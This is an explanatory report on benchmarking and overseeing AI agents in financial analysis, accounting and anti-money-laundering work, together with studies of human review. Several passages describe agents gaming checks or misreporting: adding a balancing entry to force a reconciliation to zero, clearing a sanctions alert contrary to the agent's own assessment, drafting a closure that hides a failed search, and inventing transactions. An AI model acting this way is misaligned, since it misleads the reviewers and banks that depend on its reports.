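For spreadsheets, the most detailed results are in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). Each task would take an expert at least five hours. The agent attempts each task twice, once by filling in a template and once from scratch, and Excel itself recalculates the workbook before grading. As of 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 76.67%.

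When it built models from scratch, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them holds a wrong value. The older Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% and 61%, so the newer model is slightly better on both, but the gap remains. This makes review harder, because a workbook with sensible formulas and professional formatting looks finished even when some of its numbers are wrong.

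Scores were highest (87% for the leading model) on summaries of company data, where an error doesn't affect other figures. They were lowest (70%) on discounted cash flow models and on models of leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer borrows most of the purchase price, because these are long chains of linked calculations. Vals AI warns that a high score indicates substantial but incomplete work that is not ready for a client.

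Results under stricter grading support that warning. On MBABench 2.0, which Snorkel AI publishes, an agent passes or fails each modelling task. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra, passed 16 of 101 tasks (15.8%). Claude Fable 5.1, which leads Vals AI's spreadsheet test, passed eight. The tasks also differ, so grading can't account for the whole gap between 77% and 16%, but a manager who hears only the higher number would expect far too much.

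Whether these scores are good enough depends partly on how well people do. In Fin-RATE, human experts got 92% of the single-passage questions right and 83–86% of the others. On the questions comparing companies, only 63 of the experts' 2,500 answers were factually wrong, and nearly all their other failures were incomplete answers. GPT-5 with web search, the best model on those questions, gave 716 wrong answers. Wrong answers are more serious because they may end up in a decision, whereas an incomplete answer usually only requires a follow-up question.

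*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compares full research reports by AI with 100 that analysts at two firms wrote before companies announced their quarterly results. It rates the reports on several aspects of quality. The analysts' reports scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and the AI reports 2.31, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide for buyers of AI research software. The AI reports could still be useful despite scoring about half a point lower, but two firms are a narrow sample of the profession.

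Forecasts are harder to judge by how professional a report looks. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open models on forecasting earnings per share from quarterly filings, and the models did not consistently beat individual analysts. When the researchers let the models adjust the analysts' average forecast, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the forecasts became less accurate. Larger models might do better, but a firm still shouldn't take an agent's agreement with analysts as evidence that it is right.

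### What the scores leave out

The tests mostly use public documents in a standard format, while a bank's agent may have to read a ledger with 20 years of obsolete account codes or a folder of scanned contracts. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* describes a more realistic test, designed with 175 bankers. Agents receive requests like those from senior bankers, search collections of deal documents, use the FactSet data service and deliver several files. The test still can't measure whether an agent will understand a particular bank's account codes.

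Test questions also need a single correct answer. Vals AI tests conventions that a whole industry shares, and BigFinanceBench states any assumption that isn't obvious. But a manager at a bank may ask for "EBITDA, the usual way" without explaining what that means. A high score is weak evidence that the agent will know which definition the bank uses, or ask if it doesn't know.

Test scores also don't show how much money each error involves. Suppose two agents each get 95 of 100 figures right. One makes five rounding errors of $50,000, and the other makes four of those and adds one gain it should have subtracted, as in the EBITDA example. They have the same error rate, but the second could cost its firm hundreds of millions of dollars. To compare them, the firm has to record the size and consequence of each error as well as the number of errors.

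Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they would in daily use. The experts who contributed to BigFinanceBench aimed for difficult questions, tried them on leading agents before submitting them, and recorded how the agents failed. A score of 58.8% therefore doesn't mean that an agent gets 41% of ordinary analysis wrong. AI graders add uncertainty because they may score an agent too high or too low. Eswaran and colleagues found that their AI grader reliably identified critical failures but did not match human graders on exact scores. A lead of a point or two at the top of a ranking is thus a poor reason to choose a supplier.

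### Closing the books and filing returns

None of these tests includes a month-end close or a regulatory return, so firms have less public evidence about agents in reporting than in analysis. The errors are similar, but reporting has an advantage because much of it consists of figures that must agree with other figures, and software can check whether they do. The examples below are invented.

Reconciling a ledger with a bank statement gets harder when a difference has more than one cause. Suppose the ledger shows $2,310,000 in an account and the bank shows $2,334,000. The ledger already includes a $36,000 payment that has not yet cleared the bank, and the bank has taken a $12,000 direct debit that nobody recorded in the ledger. After both corrections, each record shows $2,298,000.

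An agent trying to explain a $24,000 difference might find a payment of exactly that amount and list it as uncleared, although it cleared two days earlier. The reconciliation would then look complete, and the direct debit, which might be fraudulent, would stay hidden. Checking only that the final difference is zero would not catch the error, but ordinary software can catch it by searching the bank statement for every payment the agent lists as uncleared.

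At month-end close, accountants complete the month's accounts by reconciling them, recording costs not yet invoiced, and asking about unusual changes. A common danger is that an agent records an item in the wrong period. If a contractor repairs a roof in July and sends a $90,000 invoice in August, the cost belongs in July. An agent that goes by the invoice date makes July's profit $90,000 too high and August's $90,000 too low. The total for the two months is still right, so the mistake is easy to miss unless someone compares invoice dates with the dates of the work.

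In regulatory returns, the main difficulty is definitions. A bank's audited accounts may show loans of $900m after subtracting $20m for expected losses, while the return requires the figure before that subtraction, which is $920m. An agent that copies $900m has used a real figure, but the wrong one for the return. If the return also has lines for expected losses and net loans, software can catch the error, because $900m minus $20m doesn't equal the net figure of $900m. Without those lines, the agent or its reviewer has to read the return's instructions to catch it.

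### Checks that ordinary software can run

Accountants "tie out" a figure by tracing it to its source and confirming that the two agree. Software can do much of this checking on an agent's work without a language model. It can recalculate totals, confirm that assets equal liabilities plus equity, and test whether an opening balance plus the month's movements equals the closing balance. It can also change an input in a spreadsheet and see whether the result changes, which reveals numbers the agent typed in where a formula should be.

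These checks take few resources to run and produce the same result every time. Vals AI expects agents to build some of them into their own workbooks. One of its tasks, an analysis of a software company's customers, requires "difference checks" to confirm that totals on one sheet match those on another, rounded to the nearest whole number.

A check with no tolerance for rounding will raise false alarms. For example, Centene's ratio was 6.92 percentage points above the 85% minimum in 2025 and 1.22 points above it in 2020, a difference of 5.70 points, while the unrounded ratios give 5.71. If staff see fifty such alarms a day, they will soon ignore a real one. However, a tolerance that is too wide will let small errors through.

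For public companies, software can go further. US filings carry machine-readable labels that identify many of the figures by item, period and unit, so a program can compare these with what the agent extracted. The invented EBITDA example shows which errors this would catch:

| The agent's error | Adjusted EBITDA | Can ordinary software catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes nine months' depreciation, $60m | $495m | Yes, by comparing the period label with the question |
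| Reads $80,000 in a table of thousands as $80,000 | About $435m | Yes, from the unit label or by comparison with last year |
| Misses the footnote about the warehouse sale | $535m | Sometimes; the cash flow statement may also list the gain |
| Adds the gain | $555m | Only with a rule that gains must have a minus sign |
| Leaves out the restructuring charge, against the bank's convention | $480m | Only if the bank has written its convention as a rule |

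Adding up the numbers again would catch none of these errors, because in each case the agent added its own inputs correctly. Catching the $400m error requires a rule about what kind of item a gain is. A firm can write such rules for the 20 or 30 adjustments it makes most often, but unusual items will still need a person. A second model could review the figures, though it would make errors too. In SpreadsheetBench's March 2026 tests, the leading agent scored only 12% at debugging workbooks. Newer models may be better, but ordinary software doesn't have this weakness.

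The firm should run its checks outside the agent's workbook, in a program that the agent can't edit. When a check fails, it is reasonable to let the agent try again, since many failures have simple causes, such as a wrong column. But an agent that has to bring a difference to zero can also do so by adding a balancing entry, as in the false bank reconciliation. The program should therefore keep both the failed version and the one that passed, and show the reviewer what changed. If the only change is a new line called "other adjustments" for exactly the missing amount, the reviewer can see which entry to check.

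## Compliance work: customer checks and money-laundering alerts

Compliance work offers fewer ways to check for errors than a ledger, where software can find many of them because the figures have to agree with one another. When an agent clears a customer or closes an alert, it makes a judgement about someone who may be lying, and the bank may never learn whether that judgement was right.

The two main jobs are checking customers and investigating alerts. An alert is a transaction or customer that a monitoring system has flagged as possibly linked to money laundering or sanctions evasion.

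### Checking a customer

After collecting a new company's documents, the agent compares them with the application form and works out who ultimately owns the company, which can take some arithmetic. Suppose a bank has to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a customer. In an invented case, Ms Ortega owns 10% of the applicant directly, and 40% of a holding company that owns another 45% of it:

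10% + (40% × 45%) = 28%

Her direct stake of 10% and her indirect stake of 18% are each below the threshold, so an agent that checked them separately would miss her.

Next, the agent screens the names of the company, its directors and its owners against sanctions lists, which name the people and organisations that banks may not deal with. It also searches the news for signs of crime. Traditional news searches raise many false alarms because they confuse harmless mentions with damaging ones, according to *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026). For example, a search for "fraud" might flag a lawyer quoted in an article about someone else's trial. The agent in that paper reads what it finds, gives the customer a score and explains the score.

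Finally, the agent assembles the file and passes any doubts to compliance staff, as Anthropic's KYC screener does.

### Matching names against sanctions lists

In name screening, a program first searches sanctions lists for names similar to the customer's and raises an alert for each one it finds. An analyst then compares the customer with the list entry, for example by date of birth, and clears or escalates the alert. Because the lists are public, researchers can test language models on this work without a bank's confidential data.

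In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), who work at the US Federal Reserve, tested language models on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses. Some pairs were hard to judge by spelling alone. For example, "ABC Int'l Limited" is probably ABC International Ltd., but "A&C International LLC" is probably a different company. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method for comparing spellings and found 11% more true matches.

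The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower, taking nearly half a second per pair. Allen and Hatfield therefore used the conventional method for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. A bank would probably need a similar setup for payments, which can't be delayed for long, but could use language models more freely when opening accounts.

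Allen and Hatfield left out personal names, many of which come from other alphabets and have several accepted spellings. Such names may be harder for language models to match. On *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a collection of 756,000 pairs of records labelled by analysts, the models scored as high as 98–99%, compared with 91.3% for a rule-based method, but they had trouble with names written in different scripts.

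*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested language models at the analyst's stage, where alerts are cleared or escalated. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 synthetic customers, including 1,200 people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, often with a respelled name or a slightly wrong date of birth. Three models that a bank can run on its own computers then handled the alerts under a written policy. They escalated between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that cleared alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted. But they also cleared 1.5–2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert.

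Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed, but only because of a mistake in the data. Huyut's software had given 21 of the listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list. When these people triggered an alert, the rule correctly cleared them under the policy, but the scoring counted each one as a miss. With those 21 people excluded, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed.

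The three models made different errors. One treated small date differences as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Another treated names with a typing error or a different word order as different names. The third usually assessed both the name and the date correctly but then cleared the alert anyway. An analyst who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary software could catch this error by comparing the model's assessment with its decision. It could also compare the dates, so that the model would only have to assess the names.

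These were mid-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so larger ones may do better. But even a larger model can't catch a listed person if the first-stage search never raises an alert. The conventional search missed 31% of listed people with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, and adding a search by meaning only reduced this to 26%. For a bank with many such customers, improving the search would matter more than choosing a better model to clear the alerts.

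*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on cases involving real customers of TikTok Pay, a payment service. The agent checks its own first answer, asks a human expert when it is unsure, and stores the expert's guidance for later cases. Of 11,846 cases, 156 were true matches. When limited to 1,000 questions, the agent found 139 of them and wrongly flagged about 2,300 other customers. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases, and found 147 matches while wrongly flagging almost 1,400 customers. A match usually stops someone from opening an account, so a person would still have to review the flagged cases.

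The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Having the agent ask for help is still useful if it can detect its own uncertainty. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes another way to find doubtful cases. One model acts as the analyst, a second looks for reasons to distrust its decision, and the case goes to a person if they disagree. OpenSanctions is trying this on duplicate entries in watchlists rather than on customers. If both models make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case.

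### Investigating an alert

In a hypothetical case, a florist told its bank to expect about $30,000 a month in card payments. One week the account receives $180,000 in eleven transfers from private individuals and sends $176,000 abroad within a day. The monitoring system raises an alert.

The agent collects the account's transactions, the florist's customer file, any earlier alerts and the bank's guidance on signs of laundering. It compares the transfers with the florist's profile and looks for an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a shop. It may also try to trace where the money came from and where it went. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real laundering incidents on blockchains, includes an agent that does this by starting with a few clues and a time window, looking up transfers, and using each result to choose its next search. A bank's agent can trace money between the bank's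 own accounts in the same way, but it usually loses the trail when the money reaches another bank.

The agent then recommends closing or escalating the alert. If an investigator decides that the activity is suspicious, the agent drafts a suspicious activity report, which the firm must file with the authorities. In the US, the firm generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the activity, and the report must explain who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an official estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

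Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, add several checks to this process. Their system numbers each piece of evidence, and the model has to cite these numbers and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. Ordinary software checks that the cited evidence exists and that amounts and dates match it, and returns any errors to the model for correction. The system then changes or removes a key fact and runs the alert again. If the agent's stated reason for escalating the florist is the transfers abroad, but it still recommends escalation without them, the transfers probably weren't the real reason.

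Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on synthetic alerts modelled on a Danish bank's data:

| Method | Share of suspicious alerts escalated | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78% | 18% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Statistical model of the payment network | 71% | 46% |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 75% | 53% |

The full system wasted far less of investigators' time than the simple rules, but it missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the rules did. The language model alone missed 40%. Torres and colleagues describe their models only by size, so it is hard to tell how much better a current model would do. Still, giving the same kind of model the right evidence helped a lot, as it did with company filings.

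### Agents in use

The best-known product is the agent that FIS built with Anthropic. According to FIS (2026), when an investigator opens a case, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and flags the riskiest cases. Investigators make every decision. In May 2026, BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first to work with the agent, which was still in development. According to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026), FIS had launched it by 16 October for all US banks, including those that don't use its other software.

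The published figures come from FIS, which sells the agent. In its May announcement, FIS forecast in one passage that the agent would cut investigations "from days to minutes" and in another "from hours to minutes". FIS also named three measures for evaluating the agent: the cost of each case, the amount of low-value manual work and the time needed for review. None of them counts missed cases, and an agent could improve on all three by gathering less evidence. A bank that buys the agent should therefore add its own measure of missed cases.

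FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). This figure comes from a user rather than a seller, but it too measures only speed.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has published more detail about a system that uses a language model for a much smaller task. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system looks for "money mules", people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week using 280 measures of account activity. A language model then writes a short explanation of each score for an analyst, based on the ten measures that affected it most.

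Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. This implies about 269 confirmed money mules a month, up from 129. Most of the improvement comes from the statistical model, because it selects the alerts. The results don't show how many mules the system misses, because analysts can investigate only about 100 cases a week and nobody checks most of the rest.

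### Missed cases in 10,000 alerts

An invented example shows how an agent can have a very low error rate on the alerts it closes and still lose many suspicious cases. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are truly suspicious. Its agent escalates 96% of the suspicious ones and correctly closes 80% of the rest:

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly suspicious | 480 | 20 | 500 |
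| Harmless | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,380 | 7,620 | 10,000 |

The agent closes 7,620 alerts, including 20 suspicious cases that it should have flagged. This means 0.26% of its closures are wrong (20 ÷ 7,620), and it misses 4% of the suspicious cases (20 ÷ 500). A supplier might prefer to advertise the first figure, but the second shows how much crime gets past the agent.

The share of wrong closures is low mainly because most alerts are harmless. If only 100 of the 10,000 alerts were suspicious, the same agent would miss four of them and 0.05% of its closures would be wrong, even though it would be no better at recognising suspicious cases. If it caught only 75% of the original 500, like the full system of Torres and colleagues, it would miss 125 cases, but still only 1.6% of its closures would be wrong.

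Overall accuracy is even less useful. The agent in the table classifies 8,080 alerts correctly, or 80.8%. A program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 95% of the time but would miss every suspicious case. A bank should therefore measure the share of suspicious cases its agent catches, although this is difficult because a small sample of closed alerts will usually contain no missed cases.

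Whether 20 missed cases is too many depends on how the bank would do without the agent. Suppose its investigators can handle only 8,000 of the 10,000 alerts that arrive each month. After six months, 12,000 alerts are waiting, and if 5% of them are suspicious, that is 600 suspicious cases nobody has looked at. With the agent, investigators have 2,380 escalated alerts to read each month, and about one in five is suspicious, compared with one in twenty of all alerts. They could investigate each one more carefully and still have time to recheck some of the alerts the agent closed.

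People also miss cases, and two investigators may treat the same alert differently. Naik and colleagues write that the quality of suspicious activity reports varies widely with the investigator's experience, workload and judgement. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) also describes manual drafting as subjective and inconsistent. An agent can apply the same instructions to every alert and doesn't rush through the last ones at the end of the week.

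This consistency also means that an agent may repeat a mistake on every similar alert. If it treats payments marked "rent" as harmless, criminals who discover this can mark all their payments that way. Fifty investigators also make many mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one, so they would probably notice some of those payments.

### Why the truth is hard to know

To calculate how many suspicious cases an agent misses, a bank has to know which cases were suspicious, and it seldom does. After a bank files a report, the authorities may not investigate, may take years, or may keep the result secret. The bank learns even less about alerts it closed. If an agent closed an alert on a customer who really was laundering money, the bank might find out only if the police happened to arrest someone else involved.

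Researchers have to use substitutes for the truth about which cases are really money laundering. In synthetic data, like that of Huyut and of Torres and colleagues, the criminals are known because someone planted them, but real criminals change their methods and may not behave like the planted ones. Zhang and colleagues trained their model partly on police orders to seize money. These orders are good outside evidence, but they cover only people the police had already found.

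Their other source was the decisions of OCBC's own analysts, who also supplied the 89% figure. The analysts had read the language model's explanation of why each account looked suspicious, which may have made them more likely to agree. The bank also uses confirmed decisions to retrain the statistical model, so an analyst's mistake can become part of the next version.

He and colleagues treated the decisions of TikTok Pay's staff as correct, so the staff automatically scored 100%. If the agent found a true match that a person had overlooked, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. Such a test can only show how often an agent agrees with people. To test whether the agent is better, a bank could have several experienced investigators independently review the cases on which it and the original analyst disagreed.

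Banks also have a reason to report too much when they can't be sure whether a customer is guilty. A bank that misses a launderer may have to pay a large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little more than staff time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed case costs the bank $200,000 on average and a report costs $200 to prepare. The bank then gains by filing whenever the chance that the customer is guilty exceeds 0.1% ($200 ÷ $200,000). If an agent cuts the cost of a report to $20, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Cheaper drafting could therefore lead to more reports about innocent people.

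An agent might over-report without anyone intending it. A cautious compliance department may tell it to escalate whenever in doubt, or give it examples of past decisions by investigators who were protecting themselves. In tests, this can look like an improvement because the agent misses fewer cases. But the authorities then have more useless reports to read, and innocent customers may lose their accounts. Those customers can't correct the mistake because the bank isn't allowed to tell them about the report. A bank can watch for over-reporting by tracking the share of alerts that become reports and having someone investigate any rise not explained by a change in its customers.

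### When a good draft hides a weak investigation

Before AI agents, a clear and detailed report suggested that an investigator had done the work, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A language model can write one in seconds from very little evidence. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in compliance work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output.

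Some weak drafts contain false statements. When Naik and colleagues gave complex cases directly to older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved. In tests by Torres and colleagues, 38% of the citations by a language model working alone referred to evidence that didn't exist. With evidence and checks, the share fell to 2%.

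Naik and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among several agents, including one that checks the draft against the evidence. Six experienced investigators rated its drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness. The paper also reports a 61% time saving, but nobody timed the work. The investigators rated the drafts' efficiency at 3.06 out of 5, which is 61% of 5. By that calculation, even the lowest possible rating, 1, would count as a 20% saving.

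Missing evidence is harder to notice than false evidence. Suppose the agent recommends closing the florist's alert because it is wedding season, the average transfer of about $16,000 would fit a large event, and the account has had no earlier alerts. Each statement is true and has a valid citation. But the agent never found out where the $176,000 went because its search for the foreign recipient failed, and the draft doesn't mention the failed search.

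A reviewer who checks every citation in that draft would find no errors. The bank can reveal the gap by writing a list of questions for each type of alert, such as who received the money and whether the customer's business explains it. Software can then use the audit log to show which searches the agent ran for each question and whether they succeeded. In the florist's case, the reviewer would see a failed search beside the question about the recipient and could rerun it before deciding whether to close the alert.

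## Human review: what it catches and how to organise it

When an investigator approves the closure of the florist's alert, the audit log contains the same entry whether or not they noticed the failed search. To judge how reliable its reviews are, a firm has to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors in the reviewed items that the reviewer finds. In experiments, catch rates have ranged from 9% to 82%, depending on the kind of error, the reviewer's skill and what the reviewer had just seen.

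### Why people approve wrong work

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people both to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. An accountant who posts an agent's wrong correction makes the first mistake, and an investigator who never asks where the florist's $176,000 went makes the second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

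Time pressure makes human review less reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reduces the problem to one condition, which is that the number of items needing review, multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the time reviewers have. Suppose 10,000 items a month need ten minutes each. That takes 1,667 hours, but if the team has only 400, it can spend just 2.4 minutes on each item, and the log will still show 10,000 approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, often long before a failure reveals the problem.

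Fluent text can hide weak accounting as well as weak investigations. *When the draft becomes the truth*, an opinion piece in Accountants Daily, argues that AI drafts lack the hesitant wording and gaps in logic that prompt a partner to check a junior's work more closely.

Today's reviewers learned to spot errors by doing the work themselves as juniors. If agents prepare all the first drafts, future reviewers won't have that practice. There is little direct evidence on this in accounting so far. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes experiments on part of the question.

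Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees check all of its output before use.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking an agent's figures. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. They had planted errors like those that language models had made on the same task. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the table but broke the rules for what to count, although every screen showed the rules.

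An agent's most costly mistakes are often of that last kind, such as adding a gain it should have subtracted. Ordinary software can already find many of the errors that people are good at finding.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were sceptical of it. The participants were not accountants, so professionals might do better. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and it is harder to stay alert when only one in fifty is.

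Professional-looking work that has passed its automatic checks is especially hard to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 on the ones they got right.

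A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but people reviewing an agent that is right 98% of the time will see long runs of correct work, during which their caution could fade.

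Dissanayake and colleagues also found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result supports the worry about juniors, because people checked the work better when they knew how to do it themselves.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

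Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Much of the evidence for a strong bias came from online workers with no stake in the answer. Because the results vary so much, a firm has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate rather than rely on a published one.

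### When people improve on the AI and when they make it worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second result is less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis, which found that people with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

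Lending is a clear case where people do worse than the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, real applications whose outcomes were known. The specialists had to approve the loans they expected borrowers to repay on time.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody (approve every loan) | 66% |
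| Specialists alone | 68% |
| Specialists who saw the AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Specialists who saw only whether that estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| The AI alone | 82% |

The specialists erred by trusting the AI too little. They gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, although the AI had all the information in it and more. The simple yes-or-no signal helped because they followed it more often. Auditors can make the same mistake. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good AI-supported advice.

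In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan evaluators working with an already accurate algorithm did better than either the algorithm or the evaluators alone. The gain came from a few cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who could see those reasons chose better cases to overrule, though they didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often. They rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

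*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model recommends the terms of each loan, and a loan officer then talks to the applicant for about 30 minutes and decides. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned more on average than the researchers estimate the AI's terms would have. The gain was larger when officers recorded facts that are hard to put into a model, such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. It was smaller at peak hours, around public holidays, when the borrower came from the officer's home town, and when the officer had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

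*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice at a large European savings bank did not lower the quality of the advice.

The two lending results probably differ because of what the reviewers knew. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had no information that the AI lacked, while the Chinese officers had just interviewed the borrower. The AI in both cases was a statistical model, and an agent's memo is harder to check than a score. But the same reasoning suggests that a reviewer will add little by only rereading the memo and may add a lot by opening the ledger or calling the customer.

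### Five arrangements for 10,000 items

In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 items a month and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. A reviewer takes ten minutes per item and catches 60% of the errors in the items reviewed. The number of residual errors is then:

200 × (1 − share of errors among the reviewed items × 60%)

| Arrangement | Items reviewed | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
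|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prior approval | 10,000 | 1,667 | 120 | 80 |
| Random 20% sample | 2,000 | 333 | 24 | 176 |
| Riskiest 20%, containing 70% of the errors | 2,000 | 333 | 84 | 116 |
| Riskiest 15%, containing 60% of the errors, plus 500 random items from the rest | 2,000 | 333 | 75 | 125 |
| Only items that a second AI flags | 590 | 98 | 60 | 140 |

Full prior approval leaves the fewest errors, but 80 wrong items still go out with a reviewer's signature. That result depends on reviewers having ten minutes for each item. If the firm pays for only 833 hours and the catch rate falls to 30%, 140 errors remain. The firm would do better to review the riskiest fifth properly, which leaves 116 errors and takes less than half the time.

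Random sampling is a poor way to remove errors, since reviewers find 24 in the time they would find 84 with risk-based sampling. It is useful for measuring errors, including those nobody thought to look for, because every item has the same chance of selection. Too small a random sample can increase the total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system that automates decisions only once random checks have produced enough evidence that this is safe. In one set of transactions, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions when the random check rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10%, and 37.6% when it was 30%.

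Reviewing only risky items works if the firm knows where errors occur. It might choose large amounts, new customers, unusual adjustments and documents with poor scans. If it also selects by the money at stake, the errors it misses will tend to involve less money, but it can still miss errors that don't look risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance programme, shows that checking only the cases an AI flags leaves some types of error invisible, however well the AI detects the others. Ordinary review of unflagged cases can find them. In the example, a sample that includes 500 random items leaves nine more errors a month than the purely risk-based sample, which is a reasonable trade for knowing what goes wrong in the rest.

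In exceptions-only review, people check the work that the agent, a rule or a second AI flags, and the firm releases the rest unchecked. If the agent flags its own work, the amount of review needed depends on how well it identifies doubtful cases, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

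Reviewers who approve payments before release can stop a wrong one, whereas those who check a sample the next morning can only find it after the money has gone. Sampling after release therefore suits only work that the firm can still correct.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every item at little cost. The one in the table finds half of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct items, so people receive 590 items, 100 with errors and 490 without. They catch 60% of those 100 errors.

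*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a test of how well language models find mistakes in financial documents. It consists of 973 Chinese documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors are simple, such as the date 30 February. Others can be spotted only with knowledge of finance, such as "debt" instead of "equity", or by comparing distant passages, such as growth of 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table.

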